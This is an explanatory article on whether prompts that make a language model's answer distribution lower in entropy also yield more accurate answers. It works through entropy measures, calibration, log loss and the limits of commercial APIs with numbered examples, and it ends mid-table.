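# Judging Prompts by the Entropy of a Model's Answers: Does Lower Entropy Mean Better Answers?

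## What does it mean to judge a prompt by the model's output distribution?

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words usually produce different probabilities, and sometimes different answers. Developers therefore have to choose a wording, usually by testing several on questions with known answers. Judging prompts by the output distribution means comparing them without known answers, using only how the model divides its probability among the possible answers. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one answer and high when it is spread evenly. Entropy doesn't measure correctness, so whether a prompt that lowers it also produces more correct answers has to be tested.

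### From a prompt to an answer distribution

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the fragment "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words smaller probabilities. To write a longer text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end and computes new probabilities for the next one.

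The same method can answer a question without generating a long text. In another of their examples, the prompt is "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and the model's answer is whichever of "positive" and "negative" is more probable as the next token.

Those two numbers rarely add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to "clearly", to a line break and to thousands of other tokens. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, spell out the usual repair. They add together the tokens that begin each permitted answer (so that "positive" and "Positive" count as one), ignore everything else, and divide by what remains. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to "positive", 0.06 to "Positive", 0.04 to "negative" and 0.60 to irrelevant tokens. The permitted answers hold 0.40 in all, so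 "positive" ends up with 0.36/0.40 = 0.90 and "negative" with 0.10. This pair of numbers is the answer distribution. In symbols, for an answer y to a question x under a wording t, with P for the model's raw probability and the sum running over all permitted answers y′:

p(y | x, t) = P(y | x, t) / Σ P(y′ | x, t)

Answers longer than one token need a rule for combining the tokens' log-probabilities. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) averages them when the list of answers is fixed, and adds them up when the options are whole sentences that change from question to question.

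The division hides how much probability the model put on tokens that aren't answers. In the example, 60% of the probability was on such tokens, yet the resulting 0.90 looks the same as a 0.90 from a model that put all its probability on answers. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested the effect of the division on five small open models. They computed a standard measure of the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, once with the division and once without. The two versions differed by 0.114 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the rule for reading off the model's answer was the same. A confidence or entropy figure is hard to interpret unless its author states which version it uses.

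### Why the wording matters

A prompt template is a fixed wording with a slot for each new input. Yang and colleagues give three for sorting news stories. One is a plain question: "Which category does the following news article fall into? {text}". Another is a sentence for the model to finish: "The following news article, {text}, covers the topic of". A third lists the permitted answers: "{text} belongs in which category: Politics, Sports, Business, Science and Technology". If the slot is filled with a headline about the television audience for King Charles III's coronation, each template yields its own answer distribution. The template with the list is likely to put more of the probability on the four permitted names. The unfinished sentence could continue just as naturally with "the monarchy".

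The effect on accuracy can be large. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction before the input, separating it from the final request for an answer. On two single-sentence tasks, news classification and sentiment analysis, all five models lost between 0.061 and 0.471 in accuracy. The largest drop was for Llama-3.2-3B on news, from 0.747 to 0.276, just above the 0.25 expected from guessing. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved accuracy by at most 0.063 in either direction.

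Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring rather than the model. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested 12 templates on seven models from 2024 and early 2025. When they took the option with the highest probability as the answer, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template. When they instead let the model write its answer freely and had a second language model compare it with the key, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own scoring program, which marked most answers wrong when a model wrote out its reasoning first. It's unclear how much of the loss on news and sentiment has the same cause. The Gemma-2 result is a particular concern for entropy, since anyone who computes entropy over a fixed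 list of options starts from the same option probabilities that made the model's accuracy vary so much.

### Choosing without an answer key

The accuracy of a prompt is the share of questions on which the model's top answer is correct. Measuring it takes an answer key, which can be expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of labelling by an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that may take several hours each. Other tasks have no key. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) notes that for many complex tasks, people find it difficult or impossible to supply correct labels. *UQ* (2025) tests models on questions that nobody has yet solved and uses automatic checkers to assess their answers. Expert grading was too expensive to test the checkers fully on the unsolved questions, so *UQ* tested them partly on other datasets with known answers.

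Label-free selection means choosing a prompt without knowing the correct answers. Yang and colleagues study a version in which the chooser has a list of candidate prompts, a set of unlabelled questions and the model's output probabilities, but cannot train the model further or use any other trained system.

Researchers test such a method on tasks that have an answer key, which they hide while the method selects a prompt and then use to score its choice. The candidate with the highest score is the oracle prompt, and no method that picks a single prompt from the list can beat it. The baseline is picking at random, which on average gives the mean accuracy of the candidates.

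Reported success depends a good deal on which of these reference points a paper uses. For example, candidate prompts might average 60% accuracy, while the oracle prompt scores 80% and the prompt a method chooses scores 76%. Sorensen and colleagues report how much of the gap between the average and the oracle the method closes, which here is 16 of 20 points, or 80%. Yang and colleagues divide the chosen prompt's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by the oracle's. Applied to the accuracies above, their calculation gives 95%, but a random pick would already get 75% on average.

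### Entropy, and one question worked through

Entropy comes from communication engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a number for how uncertain we are of an outcome when we know only the probabilities. He required that it change smoothly as the probabilities change, that it grow with the number of options when all are equally likely, and that when a choice breaks down into two successive choices, the total be the weighted sum of the parts. He proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only one formula qualifies:

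H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all the options. Entropy is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model is asked "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?" with four options: Mercury, Earth, Jupiter and Saturn. The correct answer is Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours. If the model gives Jupiter a probability of 0.70 and each other option 0.10 under one prompt, Jupiter contributes 0.70 × 0.357 = 0.250 to the sum and each other option contributes 0.10 × 2.303 = 0.230, so the entropy is about 0.94 nats. If another prompt raises Jupiter to 0.97 and leaves 0.01 for each other option, the entropy drops to about 0.17 nats. The entropy is highest when all four options are equally likely, at the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39 nats.

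| Mercury | Earth | Jupiter | Saturn | Entropy (nats) | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.94 | right |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.17 | right |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | wrong |

Entropy is not quite the same thing as confidence, the probability of the top answer. A model that gives Jupiter 0.70 and Saturn the whole remaining 0.30 is exactly as confident as in the table's second row, but its entropy is only 0.61, because it has ruled out two options. (Entropy also comes in several kinds, depending on what the probabilities range over.)

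The most important row of the table is the last, where the model gives Mercury a probability of 0.97, perhaps because Mercury has the shortest year. The entropy is 0.17, the same as when the model gave Jupiter 0.97. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so swapping them between options doesn't change it. Shannon noted this property, which suited his purpose because he was measuring the load on a telegraph or telephone line. He called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

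For any model, set of prompts and list of questions, replacing the answer key with a different one may change the accuracy of every prompt, but it leaves every entropy the same. Entropy by itself therefore carries no information about correctness. If low entropy does go with correct answers, some further fact must explain why.

Whether lower entropy goes with better answers may depend on the model, the task and the prompts. Training may have left the model giving high probability mostly to true answers, as a well-calibrated model does. But a model that is reliable on common knowledge can still be confidently wrong on tasks where a popular mistake exists. The prompts matter too, since adding "As everyone knows, Mercury spins fastest" to a template will probably lower both entropy and accuracy. Using only neutral paraphrases as candidate prompts rules out that failure, but not subtler versions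 of it.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Claims that low entropy goes with correct answers can rest on quite different comparisons, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

The most familiar approach keeps the prompt fixed and compares questions or responses to decide which of a model's answers to trust. *REWIND* (2026) collected repeated answers to 500 mathematics problems and tested whether entropy, averaged over the tokens of each written response, could separate wrong responses from right ones. Entropy scored 0.746, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a randomly chosen wrong response has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about three times in four. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) finds that entropy is not enough by itself for a related use, in which a system answers only the questions that look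 safe. It combines entropy with a small classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so the method needs an answer key.

Another comparison keeps the question fixed and varies the prompt. Choosing the better wording for a question can improve accuracy. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each per wording. They compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". One wording's success rate was 61 percentage points higher on one question, and the other wording's was 63 points higher on another. These are the largest gaps among the 198 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain differences of that size over 100 runs.

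Later work also finds that the effect of a prompt's wording varies from question to question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, studied four models and found that one template is rarely the best or the worst on every example. The interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and more than 70% on some tasks. Even Hua and colleagues, who think prompt sensitivity is overstated, found a similar pattern on hard questions. Their human markers checked answers to 50 graduate-level science questions under all 12 templates, and for only 52% of the questions were the answers all right or all wrong.

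Per-question selection, which means choosing a prompt separately for each question, would exploit these swings. It could beat the oracle prompt, because different prompts produce correct answers on different questions. But it requires knowing which prompt to pick, and Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Prompting Science Report 3* that there is "no reliable way to predict which questions will benefit from which prompts". Choosing the lowest-entropy prompt for each question assumes that entropy provides such a way.

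The remaining comparison is between prompts over a whole task. This means averaging each prompt's entropy over all the questions and checking whether prompts with lower averages have higher accuracy. Much of the difference between prompts on individual questions cancels out in the average. In the politeness experiment, the two wordings differed by at most 4 points over the full test on GPT-4o, which was not statistically significant, although the smaller GPT-4o mini showed one significant gap of 6.6 points. To work here, an entropy score has to detect the differences that remain after averaging.

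Success at comparing questions does not guarantee success at comparing prompts. Suppose half the questions in a task are easy and half are hard, and two prompts give these invented results:

| | Entropy, easy | Accuracy, easy | Entropy, hard | Accuracy, hard | Mean entropy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.2 | 95% | 1.0 | 50% | 0.6 | 72.5% |
| Prompt B | 0.1 | 85% | 0.5 | 40% | 0.3 | 62.5% |

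Under either prompt, the model is right more often on the questions where its entropy is lower. Someone who saw only that pattern might well choose prompt B, which has half the average entropy but is ten points less accurate. Entropy varies with the difficulty of the questions in both rows, but the rows differ because prompt B makes the model more confident on all the questions without making it right more often.

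## Which entropy is being measured?

"The entropy of the model's answer" can mean four different quantities. All four use Shannon's formula, but they apply it to the probabilities of the permitted answers, of tokens, of the final answers from repeated runs, or of the meanings of those answers. A prompt with low entropy by one measure can have high entropy by another. The measures also differ in how much computation and what access to the model they require.

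| Measure | Probabilities range over | What the user needs | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | Permitted answers | Token probabilities at one position | One prediction, no text |
| Average token entropy | The vocabulary, at each position | Token probabilities at every position | One full response |
| Answer entropy | Final answers from repeated runs | Text only | Several full responses |
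| Semantic entropy | Meanings of repeated responses | Text, and a way to match meanings | Several full responses, plus the matching |

This computation has to be repeated for every prompt. Sorensen and colleagues compared 20 templates on 500 inputs from each dataset, which takes 10,000 next-token predictions per dataset. Measuring answer entropy with five runs for each pair of template and input would take 50,000 complete responses.

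### Entropy over the permitted answers

First-token entropy is the measure in the planet example, the entropy of the answer distribution:

H = −Σ p(y | x, t) log p(y | x, t)

Adding up the probabilities of the tokens that begin each permitted answer requires a rule for which tokens count. Sorensen and colleagues used a program that converts each token to lower case, removes spaces, and counts it towards an answer that begins with it. "YES", " yes" and the fragment "ye" all count towards "yes". The rule can't distinguish between answers that begin alike, so they dropped quiz questions with options such as "the dog" and "the cat".

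Dividing by the total probability of the permitted answers can change which prompt has the lower entropy. In the table below, prompt A is the sentiment example from earlier. Prompt B is an invented example for which the model assigns nearly all the probability to the two permitted answers.

| | "positive" | "negative" | Other tokens | Entropy after dividing | Entropy with "other" as a third outcome |
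|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Prompt B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

After the division, prompt A has the lower entropy. If "other" counts as an outcome, prompt B does. The two versions are linked by Shannon's rule for successive choices. With M for the share of probability on permitted answers, and h(M) for the entropy of the split between permitted answers and everything else:

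H(with "other") = h(M) + M × H(after dividing)

A small M also magnifies errors. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) proves that if the probabilities have a total error of e before the division, perhaps because the user left out a synonym, their total error afterwards is at most 2e/M. An error of 0.03 can grow to 0.075 when M is 0.80, and to 0.30 when M is 0.20. Two precautions are possible without an answer key. Dixon's is to report M next to the divided probabilities. Sorensen and colleagues inspect a few inputs before computing any scores, and rewrite a template if its most probable next token is something like "I", "think" or a line break.

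But high coverage doesn't make the entropy meaningful. Dixon ran simulations in which a model read some evidence and chose among three possible states. Because he had built the simulations, he knew the exact probability of each state given the evidence. If the model's entropy reflected how inconclusive the evidence was, it should have correlated with the entropy of those exact probabilities, but the correlation was about −0.001. After he fitted a correction to the model's probabilities on 240 scenarios, the correlation on new scenarios was 0.742.

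Dixon credits the improvement to both the correction and grouping phrases by meaning. The grouping can't have contributed much, because the three permitted codes already held more than 99.9999% of the probability. The problem was miscalibration, which he could correct only because he knew the exact probabilities for the 240 scenarios. Someone choosing a prompt without an answer key has no comparable information. The simulations used two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 and compared scenarios rather than prompts.

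### Lower entropy with a lower top probability

Entropy and top probability can rank prompts differently when used to measure a model's confidence. Suppose a model's probabilities for four options are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 under one prompt, and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 under another. The entropy is 0.69 nats under the first prompt and 1.09 under the second, because ruling options out lowers entropy even when the model can't decide between those that remain. Choosing the prompt with lower entropy would therefore select the first. But the top probability is only 0.5 under the first prompt, compared with 0.6 under the second, so if the probabilities are calibrated, the second prompt gives the right answer more often.

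With only two options, this can't happen on a single question, since the top probability fixes the entropy, but it can happen when the user averages over questions. Suppose that on two yes/no questions, prompt A gives top probabilities of 0.50 and 1.00, and prompt B gives 0.78 on both. Prompt A has the lower average entropy (0.35 against 0.53) but also the lower average top probability (0.75 against 0.78). Average entropy favours prompts that put nearly all the probability on one answer for some questions and spread it almost evenly for others.

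### Average token entropy

When a model writes a whole response, it produces a probability distribution at every position. Average token entropy is the mean of their entropies over the T tokens of the response:

H(average) = (1/T) Σ H(t)

It takes just one response, but most of the tokens in a response have little to do with the answer. If a model writes at its normal settings, the entropies at all positions add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole text. That total has two parts:

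H(text) = H(answer) + H(text given answer)

The second part is the variety of ways to phrase the same answer, and in a long response it can be much larger than the first. If the entropy is also divided by length, a template that makes the model restate the question first will probably lower the average, because each copied token is nearly certain. This drop has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

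In short responses, the average may have the opposite problem and hardly vary. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models of about a billion parameters or fewer on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of small model, larger model and benchmark, the small model's average token entropy was below 0.01 bits (0.007 nats), for right and wrong answers alike. The small models tended to reply with just "A" or "Yes", and gave each token a probability above 0.999. The 35 combinations include only four small models, because Mudgal counted a model again each time he paired it with a different larger one.

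One of Mudgal's examples gives reason to doubt these figures. A model answers "D" with a token entropy of 0.000, yet five runs on the same question give D, A, B, D and C. If "D" really had a probability above 0.999, fewer than one in 200 sets of five runs would include a different letter. The program may have computed token entropy under different settings from those it used for the repeated runs. Either way, the study is only weak evidence that token entropy carries no signal in small models. *REWIND* found that token entropy separated wrong responses from right ones fairly well on longer mathematical solutions.

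### Repeated answers and their meanings

A user can measure answer entropy without token probabilities by running the same prompt k times, extracting the final answer from each response, and treating the share of runs ending in each answer as that answer's probability. If three of five runs end in Jupiter and two in Saturn, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67 nats.

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) call this quantity answer instability. They gave 130 prompts to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), ran each prompt five times on each model and took the majority answer. All five runs agreed for 421 of the 520 prompt-model pairs, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. For the other 99 pairs, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time, but 40 of the 101 errors came from pairs in which the model gave the same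 wrong answer five times.

The signal also varied by task. On the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, answer entropy scored 0.656 on multiple-choice questions, 0.680 on school mathematics and 0.963 on instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The last figure shouldn't count as label-free evidence, because the entropy for those instructions was calculated from a program's verdicts on whether each response had obeyed, and those verdicts are themselves correctness labels.

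Counting answers works when each answer has one form. If three runs produce "Jupiter", "The planet Jupiter" and "It's Jupiter", a program that compares strings of text will count three different answers and report the highest entropy possible for three runs. Semantic entropy, which Mudgal takes from earlier work by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, avoids this by grouping responses with the same meaning before applying the formula. With q(c) for the share of responses in group c:

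H(semantic) = −Σ q(c) log q(c)

Grouping matters when comparing prompts, because a new wording can change which synonym the model is more likely to use. Dixon gives a medical illustration. Under one wording, a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review", 0.15 to "immediate escalation" and 0.40 to "routine follow-up". Under another, it assigns them 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. The entropy over phrases is 1.01 nats under the first wording and 1.05 under the second, which looks like a small difference in confidence. Grouping the two urgent phrases gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 under both wordings, so the entropy is 0.67 nats for both.

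Semantic entropy requires a rule for deciding which answers mean the same thing. Mudgal's method for free text compares the words in two responses without regard to their order, so it would treat "Saturn is larger than Earth" and "Earth is larger than Saturn" as the same. His five benchmarks don't test this method because they all have fixed options, so what he calls semantic entropy there is just answer entropy. Arana and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicts errors no better than answer entropy, but they matched answers exactly for both measures and acknowledge that the two are "functionally equivalent" on such tasks. Neither study shows how much grouping answers by meaning helps with open-ended text.

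### What temperature and a small sample do to the estimate

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the program picks a token. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Values below 1 favour the tokens that were already probable. Mudgal sampled at 0.7, as did Arana and colleagues. For the planet question, with a probability of 0.70 on Jupiter and 0.10 on each other option, this temperature raises Jupiter's probability to 0.84 and lowers the entropy from 0.94 nats to 0.61. When the model reasons first, the temperature acts on every token of the reasoning, and no simple formula gives its effect on the final answer. Entropy figures are comparable only if they were measured at the same temperature.

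Five runs also give a coarse estimate, with only seven possible values: 0 when all the runs agree, 0.50 for a split of four to one, then 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33, and 1.61 when every run differs. Arana and colleagues had the system answer only when entropy was below a threshold, and accuracy stayed at 90.5% for every threshold from 0 to 0.5. They present this as a strength and conclude that the threshold needs no careful tuning, but these thresholds all let through the same answers because entropy can't fall between 0 and 0.50.

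The estimate is also too low on average. A model that guesses evenly among four options has an entropy of 1.39 nats, but the average estimate from five runs is 1.01, because five runs often miss an option. For a model that always gives the same answer, the estimate is correct. The size of the error therefore depends on the entropy, and averaging over more questions doesn't remove it. More questions do reduce the random scatter, which is considerable. At a temperature of 1, the model that gives Jupiter a probability of 0.70 will produce five identical answers, and so an estimated entropy of zero, about 17% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, this will happen about 43% of the time.

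More runs reduce both the scatter and the bias, but they use more tokens. Mudgal's system, which took five samples and passed doubtful questions to a larger model, used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

### Entropy after a chain of reasoning

Many prompts ask the model to reason step by step before answering, and recent models often do so unprompted. The user can then measure the entropy of the answer probabilities after the reasoning, just before the model states its answer. By that point the reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the entropy will be close to zero. Another run might have reached a different answer with the same certainty.

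Write Y for the answer and R for the chain of reasoning, with the question and prompt held fixed. The entropy of the answer then splits exactly into two terms:

H(Y) = H(Y given R) + I(Y;R)

H(Y given R) is the entropy left in the answer after the model writes a chain, averaged over all the chains it might write. I(Y;R) is the mutual information between answer and chain, which measures how much the answer depends on the chain. Sorensen and colleagues choose prompts by a different mutual information, between answers and questions. A user who reads the answer probabilities after one chain has a single sample of H(Y given R) and no information about I(Y;R).

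Suppose 60% of the chains on the planet question lead to Jupiter and 40% to Saturn, and that each chain ends with probability 0.99 on the planet it leads to and 0.01 on the other. After any one chain, the entropy is 0.06 nats. Averaged over all chains, Jupiter's probability is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, and the entropy is 0.67 nats. The remaining 0.62 nats, more than nine-tenths of the total, comes from disagreement between chains.

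Measuring entropy at the answer position can distort a comparison of prompts. If one template asks for an immediate answer and another asks for reasoning first, the reasoning template will nearly always have lower entropy there, because the text before that position already contains the conclusion. This would happen even if the reasoning didn't improve accuracy. A fair comparison uses the entropy of the final answer Y under both templates, and estimating it for the reasoning template requires running several complete chains. The user can then compute the entropy from the counts of each final answer or, if token probabilities are available, average the answer distributions from all the chains and take the entropy of the average.

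### Which commercial models still show their probabilities

The choice of measure often depends on what the company running the model allows. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities, along with the temperature setting, unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", so they can in principle supply first-token entropy for answers without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer it. With the earlier GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, developers posting in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, could get the chosen token's probability but often got a server error when they asked for those of alternative tokens.

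Google has moved in the same direction. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud service in July 2025. About a year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models returned none (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply said this was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer provide them.

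Anthropic's interface ignores the request. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide for developers switching from OpenAI, the interface also returns only one response per call, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists the same temperature restriction for that model and adds that its reasoning is always on. A user can still measure answer entropy on Claude Fable 5 by sending the same prompt many times, but can't repeat the experiments at temperature 0.7 or see the answer probabilities before the model reasons.

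An interface that returns probabilities may return only some of them. A post in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, gives the maximum as 20 alternatives per token. That is usually enough to cover four answer letters, but not to calculate average token entropy, which depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary. When the 20 listed tokens hold 95% of the probability, the missing 5% adds about 0.2 nats if three tokens share it equally, and about 0.7 nats if 100,000 do. As Dixon points out, the probability of an unlisted token is unknown, and a program that treats it as zero will understate the entropy.

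Asking the model to write its confidence as a number avoids all these limits but may lose information. Dixon compared the two approaches on 200 short market reports. The category with the highest phrase probability was correct for 88.5% of the reports, and the category with the highest written confidence was correct for 81.5%.

Open-weight models have none of these restrictions. Anyone who runs one can read the probability of every token at any temperature. Mudgal ran all his experiments on a single Apple computer. For the strongest closed models, outside researchers can study answer entropy and semantic entropy, but only the developers can check whether token probabilities would give a better signal.

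## When should a more confident prompt also be a more accurate one?

Whichever entropy a user measures, it helps choose a prompt only if the model's probabilities are related to how often its answers are right, through either calibration or discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination means that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. Calibration matters for comparing prompts over a whole task, and in particular whether the model is equally overconfident under every prompt.

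### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The user sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, finds the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, drops the minus signs, and averages the results, weighting each bin by its number of answers n(b):

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 50 with confidence 0.6, of which 70% are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.10. But the model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, so the errors cancel in the average, and its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75.

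Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. A model that gives 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.95 to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, but if it is also right 75% of the time, its average confidence of 0.98 is 23 points too high.

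Some real models have neither property. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images. They sampled 20 or more answers per question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. On one dataset's closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers such as yes and no, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer to a question practically every time, whether or not the answer was right. Its average confidence was 1.000, its accuracy was 0.803 and its AUROC was 0.500.

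Calibration is the easier of the two to fix. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which passes each confidence through an S-shaped curve fitted on answers already marked right or wrong. When models of 7 to 8 billion parameters stated their confidence as a number, the correction cut their average ECE from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions. AUROC didn't change, because the curve keeps the answers in the same order.

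Some papers use "calibration" in other senses. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) use it for AUROC in *Mapping from Meaning*, and other researchers use it for correcting a model's bias towards particular answers.

### The condition for ranking two prompts correctly

A prompt's overconfidence gap is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Rearranged, that gives:

accuracy = confidence − gap

For two prompts A and B, subtracting one equation from the other gives:

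accuracy(B) − accuracy(A) = [confidence(B) − confidence(A)] − [gap(B) − gap(A)]

The more confident of two prompts is also the more accurate one exactly when its lead in confidence is larger than the amount by which its gap (confidence minus accuracy) exceeds the other prompt's. Suppose prompt A has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.78, and prompt B has a confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.74. B leads by 0.12 in confidence, but its gap is 0.18 and A's is 0.02, a difference of 0.16. Someone choosing by confidence would pick B, which is four percentage points less accurate.

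Miscalibration does no harm here if it is equal across prompts. If confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.18 for both prompts, A's accuracy would be 0.62 and B's 0.74, and confidence would rank them correctly despite being far too high for both. The gaps don't have to match exactly. If B's were only 0.10, its accuracy would be 0.82 and it would still be the right choice. The ranking can be wrong when a change of wording raises confidence more than accuracy for only one of the prompts.

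A low ECE limits how misleading a prompt's confidence can be, since the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy can never be larger than its ECE. If A and B had ECEs of 0.02 and 0.05, their gaps could differ by at most 0.07, so A would have to be more accurate if its average confidence were 0.12 higher. But equal ECEs don't show that the more confident prompt is more accurate, because the ECE doesn't reflect the direction of the error. Two prompts could both have an ECE of 0.10 when one is overconfident by ten points and the other is underconfident by ten.

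The condition doesn't depend on discrimination. Average confidence can equal accuracy under a prompt with no discrimination, and can be 23 points off under one with perfect discrimination. So a result for a fixed prompt, such as *REWIND*'s, doesn't carry over to choosing between prompts.

The results of Byun and colleagues include a case that fails the condition, although it compares two models rather than two prompts. Over all their questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was 13 points more confident than InternVL3-8B (0.943 versus 0.811) but about one point less accurate (0.605 versus 0.618).

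Computing the gap requires labels, so someone choosing a prompt without them has to assume that the gaps are similar across prompts. Platt scaling doesn't avoid this problem, because fitting a separate curve for each prompt requires graded answers from that prompt, and those already give an estimate of its accuracy.

### Entropy and log loss

The corresponding condition for entropy involves log loss, which scores a model's probabilities against an answer key. The log loss on a question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If that probability is 0.97, the loss is 0.03 nats, and if it is 0.01, the loss is 4.61 nats.

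Suppose a model gives the same distribution p on many questions, and that it is fully calibrated, so that an option with probability p(y) turns out to be correct on a share p(y) of them. The average log loss over those questions is then

−Σ p(y) log p(y)

which is the entropy of p. This holds for every distribution the model produces, so under full calibration expected log loss equals expected entropy. Take the distribution with 0.70 on the top answer and 0.10 on each of three others, which has an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the top answer is correct 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the log loss is also 0.94. If the top answer is correct only half the time, the log loss rises to 1.33 while the entropy stays where it was. The difference of 0.39 comes entirely from miscalibration.

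Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, apply the same idea to written text. They let models continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs, and compared the entropy of what the models wrote with their log loss on what people had written. In models not trained as assistants, entropy was too high and grew as the text got longer. Larger models had nearly the same problem with articles and stories but did better on code. Training models to follow instructions lowered their entropy but raised their log loss, and in the largest models entropy ended up too low. The study measures fit to human text, not whether answers are correct, and it again compares models rather than prompts.

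Even full calibration ties entropy to accuracy only loosely. It makes average confidence equal to accuracy, and average entropy equal to log loss. But as the previous section showed, a prompt can have lower entropy and a lower top probability at once. For four options and a fully calibrated model, it is possible to work out which accuracies are compatible with a given average entropy:

| Average entropy (nats) | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
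|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 48% | 79% |
| 0.17 | 88% | 97% |

For a given entropy, accuracy is lowest when the model rules some options out and splits its probability evenly among the rest. It is highest when the model gives its favourite answer the same probability on every question and spreads the remainder evenly over the other options. A fall in entropy from 0.94 to 0.17 nats guarantees that accuracy improves by at least 18 points, but a fall from 0.94 to 0.75 doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the ranges of possible accuracy overlap. If the model is calibrated and the user can see its probabilities, average confidence is a better guide to accuracy than entropy.

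### How much accuracy a rise in confidence has to bring

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out how much more accurate a model has to become before extra confidence pays off in log loss. (Perplexity, the measure in their title, is the exponential of log loss, so both rank models in the same order.) They consider questions with two options and a model that has the same confidence c on all of them. With accuracy a, its log loss is:

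L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

If confidence rises to c′, the log loss stays the same only if accuracy reaches the critical value:

a′ = [L + log(1 − c′)] / [log(1 − c′) − log c′]

The derivation applies just as well to two prompts for one model. Assume that prompts A and B from the earlier example have two options per question and constant confidence:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) | Log loss minus entropy |
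|---|---|---|---|---|---|
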